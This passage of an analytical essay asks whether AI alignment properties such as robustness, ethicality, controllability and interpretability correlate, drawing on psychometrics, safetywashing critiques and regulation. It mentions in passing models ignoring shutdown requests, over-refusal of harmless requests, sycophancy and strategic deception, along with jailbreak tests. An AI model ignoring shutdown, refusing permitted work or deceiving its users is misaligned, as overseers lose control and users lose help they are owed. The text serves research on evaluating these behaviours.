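Results for narrower behaviours are mixed. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that increasing or decreasing sycophantic praise had little effect on how often a model agreed with the user. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that giving in to pressure and changing one's mind for good reasons use overlapping parts of a model, so suppressing one often suppresses the other. Training a model to resist manipulation could therefore also make it less likely to accept a valid correction.

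In *SteeringSafety* (2025), suppressing refusal consistently made models more sycophantic, but its effect on their moral judgements varied between models.

### Which pairs have changed together or separately

The table shows the evidence for each pair of properties.

| Pair | Changed together | Changed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and ethicality | Pruning; imitation of reasoning; beneficial-trait training | Pruning of Qwen lowered only robustness |
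| Robustness and interpretability | Robust training of image classifiers; beneficial-trait training | Gradients became less meaningful in extremely robust image classifiers |
| Robustness and controllability | Beneficial-trait training | Resistance to harmful personas rose without loss of helpful steerability |
| Ethicality and interpretability | Beneficial-trait training | Harmful models could still partly describe their own harmfulness |
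| Ethicality and controllability | Beneficial-trait training | Not tested |
| Controllability and interpretability | Beneficial-trait training | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for robustness and ethicality, which often change together but don't have to. For the four other pairs that involve controllability or ethicality, the only evidence that the two properties change together comes from the beneficial-trait experiment, which rewarded several properties at once. The evidence that they change separately is also weak for two of these pairs, because following a helpful persona is only a small part of controllability and describing oneself accurately is only a small part of interpretability.

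The largest gap in the evidence is about controllability. None of these experiments trained a language model only to accept correction and shutdown, then measured whether it became less ethical, easier to attack or harder to understand.

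## What correlated scores would mean for the categories of alignment

Better tests might show that scores for robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality all rise and fall together. Whether one category should then replace the four would depend on why the scores move together and what people use the categories for.

### Two names for one thing

In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", since the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*, conscientiousness and motivation account for most of what grit could explain about academic achievement.

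If two of the four properties, such as robustness and ethicality, were really the same property, an average of all four would count it twice.

| | Robustness | Ethicality | Controllability | Interpretability | Average of four | Average with the shared property counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

Model A looks safer only because its best property is counted twice, under two names. Longer lists can have the same problem. A plain average of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours would give 43 percent of the weight to honesty and manipulation and 8 percent to robustness.

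A safety property may also be another name for capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues give the example of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that surpass their supervisors. Researchers in this field often use GPQA, a science test, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. Scores on both correlate with capability at least as strongly as scores on ordinary ability benchmarks correlate with one another. A developer could therefore report progress on oversight just by training a larger model.

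Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. It can happen without dishonesty, since people may assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, but companies also want good publicity and researchers want grants. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind has used BBQ's answerable questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators included them only for comparison with the unanswerable ones.

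### Defining safety by its separability from capability

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Researchers would report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and developers would claim safety progress only if safety had improved more than capability gains alone would explain. Researchers would concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own.

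They want to rely on measurement because verbal arguments can support either side. One could argue that robustness should come with capability, because a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. One could also argue that it might not, because intelligent people still fall for optical illusions. Both arguments sound plausible, but neither would lead a reader to expect that scores on some robustness tests would correlate with capability while scores on others would not.

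The word "separable" is a little misleading, though, because it suggests that scores must be independent of capability. Scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, have a strong negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues still consider WMDP a good safety benchmark, because a more capable model scores worse unless its developer intervenes. They require only that greater capability doesn't raise the score by itself.

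The main objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with scale. Newer cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, but brakes are still a safety feature. A correlation also doesn't show whether the best models are safe enough. Suppose each generation of agents acts harmfully half as often per task as the last, but people give it five times as many tasks. There would be 2.5 times as many harmful acts each generation, even though safety per task had improved with capability.

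Ren and colleagues discuss a related argument, that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals don't, so alignment needs attention however well it correlates with capability. They reply that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it also means that a benchmark's high correlation with capability can't show that the problem will go away.

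Another response is to keep a correlated benchmark but use it only to compare safety techniques on the same model, which holds capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work, but they don't expect researchers to stick to it. In early research on classifying corrupted images, for example, some metrics controlled for capability, but researchers later drifted back to metrics that didn't.

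Their proposal is more convincing as a rule for allocating research effort and credit than as a definition of safety. If a property improves with scale, extra research on it may be less urgent, but the people who use a model still depend on that property.

### What people use the categories for

Categories can be useful even if they don't correspond to latent factors. Some neighbourhoods have more fires and more burglaries than others, but cities usually have separate fire brigades and police because fires and burglaries need different responses. Similarly, a developer might reduce jailbreaks by training on examples of attacks, and reduce ignored shutdown requests by giving agents a way to check who sent them, and different teams may be responsible for each.

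In *Beyond redundancy*, Hartman (2026) makes a similar argument about organisational psychology, where researchers complain of too many overlapping concepts. Hartman suggests treating concepts as shared tools and judging them by how well they organise experience, support inference and guide action. Wulff and Mata also warn against always merging similar concepts. For example, the stress a person feels is related to their cortisol response, but a theory may need both.

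Even a very strong correlation leaves many exceptions. If two properties correlate at 0.9 and both have normally distributed scores, about one model in seven will be above average on one and below average on the other. Anyone who tested only the first property and inferred the second from it would misjudge those models.

The correlation may also not hold for later models, and dropping a category could itself be the reason. Suppose robustness and ethicality correlate at 0.9, so a regulator stops testing ethicality. Developers then work on their robustness scores in ways that have nothing to do with ethicality, some more than others. The new correlation is

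new r = 0.9 / √(1 + v)

where v is the variance that this work adds to the robustness scores, as a multiple of their original variance. If the work doubles the variance (v = 1), the correlation falls to 0.64. If it quadruples the variance (v = 3), the correlation falls to 0.45. The robustness test was a good substitute for the ethicality test only while nobody was using it as one.

### Composites and common causes

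Weak correlations between tests of one property don't always count against the property either. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, distinguish two kinds of concept. The first kind causes the things that researchers measure. Melancholia, for example, causes low mood, tiredness and poor sleep, just as a latent factor raises or lowers the scores on several tests. Because the measures share a cause, they should correlate, and leaving one out makes little difference.

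The second kind of concept is a composite, which consists of its parts. Life stress, for example, combines events such as losing a job, getting divorced and losing a relative:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

Here η is the person's level of life stress, the x's are the events, the γ's are their weights, and ζ is everything the listed events don't account for. Leaving out an event changes what "life stress" means. The events may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. For example, divorced people aren't necessarily more likely to lose a relative.

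The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues compare with safety concepts, is another composite. According to *Newborn clinical condition assessment using infrared thermography*, each of its five signs counts for up to 2 points, and if the total is below 7 five minutes after birth, doctors repeat the assessment every five minutes until the baby is 20 minutes old. Each sign is included because it is evidence of the baby's condition.

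Alignment could be a composite too, in which case an aligned model would be one that is robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. The four scores wouldn't need to correlate, and a correlation wouldn't make any of them redundant.

But a single total could be dangerous because, as Avila and colleagues warn, high and low scores can cancel out. A model that scores 95 on three properties and 20 on controllability averages 76, so it ranks above a model that scores 75 on all four, even though the first model may ignore most requests to stop. If any one failure could be very harmful, the lowest score is more informative than the average.

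Researchers could also misuse the idea of a composite to excuse bad tests. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* discusses scores that rate signs of drug withdrawal in newborn babies. Withdrawal causes the signs, so they should correlate, but studies found that many of them don't. The paper therefore treats the scores as composites. But low correlations could also mean that some signs are hard to assess, so low correlations alone don't show that a concept is a composite. Researchers who think robustness is a composite should list its parts, and say why each is needed, before they look at the correlations.

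### The dispute over general intelligence

Psychologists have argued for a century about what a general factor means. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, *g*, which he thought of as mental energy. Later researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Factor analysis can't settle the question because a general factor model will fit any set of tests that all correlate positively, as critics quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* point out.

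One alternative is that each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. A difficulty for this "sampling" theory is that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas damage to shared processes should impair many.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities strengthen one another as they develop, which they call mutualism. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They compare this to a set of lakes. If some lakes have cleaner water, more fish and more kinds of plants than others, biologists don't need to look for a single factor of lake quality, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. In their model, an ability x grows at the rate

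dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is how fast ability i grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. Suppose there are two abilities, and their limits are unrelated and vary equally between people. If each helps the other with strength M, their final levels correlate at 2M / (1 + M²). With M = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, although the abilities have no common cause. That is about the average correlation between Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours.

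There is some direct evidence for mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning improved more in vocabulary. Neither the *g* theory nor the other theory in the comparison predicted this. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* suggests that mutualism, sampling and *g* may all play a role.

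The same explanations could apply to alignment scores. A common cause might be a general disposition to do what people want. In a sampling account, many tests would depend on a shared skill, such as recognising harmful requests. Mutualism might work through developers. If they can understand a model's reasoning, they may notice when it ignores instructions or treats people unfairly, and train it to stop. Nobody has tested this last possibility, so it is speculative.

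If a common cause explains the correlations, developers should try to improve it directly, which will benefit all four properties. If the tests share a skill, improving that skill will help only with the tests that use it. If the properties support one another, neglecting interpretability could eventually hold back the other three. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that under mutualism *g* is an index that causes nothing, so looking for it in genes or the brain is useless. A general alignment factor might also be only an index, in which case interpretability researchers would not find it inside a model.

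### One name for several things

The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" that correlated at only 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another. Many terms in AI research could cause this problem. *Rigor in AI* (2025) mentions "hallucination" and "value alignment", which have competing definitions.

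*Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) discusses a way to check for both fallacies. If two measures capture the same thing, they should have similar correlations with other variables. AdvGLUE and jailbreak tests are both called robustness tests, but in Ren and colleagues' panel, only AdvGLUE scores rose with capability. Even with only 26 models, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. "Controllability" can also refer to different things, from following formatting instructions to accepting shutdown.

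A category can also be too broad and overlap with another at the same time. Hartman gives the example of commitment to an employer, which can mean wanting to stay, feeling obliged to stay, or having too much to lose by leaving. Across many studies, the first two correlate at about 0.63, but the third is only weakly related to either. Robustness may be similar. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to belong with refusing harmful requests, which is part of ethicality, while accuracy on altered text is closer to capability. Splitting robustness would make more sense than merging all of it with ethicality.

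Hartman argues that researchers worry too much about redundant names and too little about ambiguous ones, partly because standard statistical methods detect redundancy more easily. As a result, they merge concepts that they should clarify. AI researchers can avoid this by checking for both problems. For example, the scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers whether an evaluation agrees with related measures and whether it distinguishes its target from similar behaviours, such as strategic deception from sycophancy.

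### What each result would justify

The table lists possible results of a full multitrait-multimethod test and what each would justify.

| Result | Research priorities | Reporting one safety score | Regulation that relies on evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | Work on all four, since progress on one may not help the others | Report four scores, because an average hides weaknesses | Require a test of each property |
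| One factor | Find out what causes it, and whether training one property improves the rest | Reasonable for ranking models | Use the score for screening, but keep separate tests for severe failures |
| Capability only | Prefer problems that larger models won't solve, and design tests that capability doesn't improve | Call it a capability score | Don't accept a higher score as evidence of safety work, but still limit failure rates |
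| Method only | Improve the tests before comparing properties | Not justified | Specify the prompts and scorer, and require a second method |
| Factors that cut across the names | Study the factors, such as refusal strictness, directly | Report one score per factor, since opposite effects can cancel out | Set requirements for specific behaviours, not for "robustness" |
| Untested cells | Build the missing tests | State which properties the score leaves out | Don't count a missing test as a pass, and ask for other evidence |

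Real results would probably match several rows at once. For instance, refusal scores might reflect a factor that spans several categories, AdvGLUE scores might mostly reflect capability, and interpretability might still have no scores. A regulator would then need different rules for different tests.

Method effects already matter for regulation. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reports that regulatory frameworks increasingly use benchmark results, and recommends tying safety claims to the measurement choices that produced them. If a law required a model to give unsafe answers less than 20 percent of the time but didn't name a scorer, a developer could pass by choosing a lenient scorer.

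A regulator could not use any of these results to determine whether a model is safe enough. If every model's failure rate doubled, all the correlations would stay the same. Even if there were only one factor, the regulator would still have to decide how many failures of each kind to allow.

### Other ways to divide alignment

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness is likely to follow capability closely, since people prefer smarter assistants. Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 between capability and scores on two benchmarks that measure how much people or LLM judges like a model's answers. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, because models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. A strong negative correlation between them would be a good reason to keep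 both categories, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if developers measured only harmlessness.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk management framework, including validity and reliability, security and resilience, fairness, and accountability and transparency. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others, so we should expect some correlation. Accountability depends largely on the organisation that runs a system, so no score for the model alone can measure it. Correlated model scores would therefore be a weaker argument for merging NIST's categories than for merging the four in Ji and colleagues' survey, which are all meant to be properties of AI systems.

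NIST also divides what Ji and colleagues call robustness. It discusses performance under unfamiliar conditions as part of validity and reliability, and attacks as part of security and resilience. This division fits the scores better than a single category would, but not exactly. AdvGLUE would probably count as a security test, yet its scores follow the same pattern as those of an ability test.
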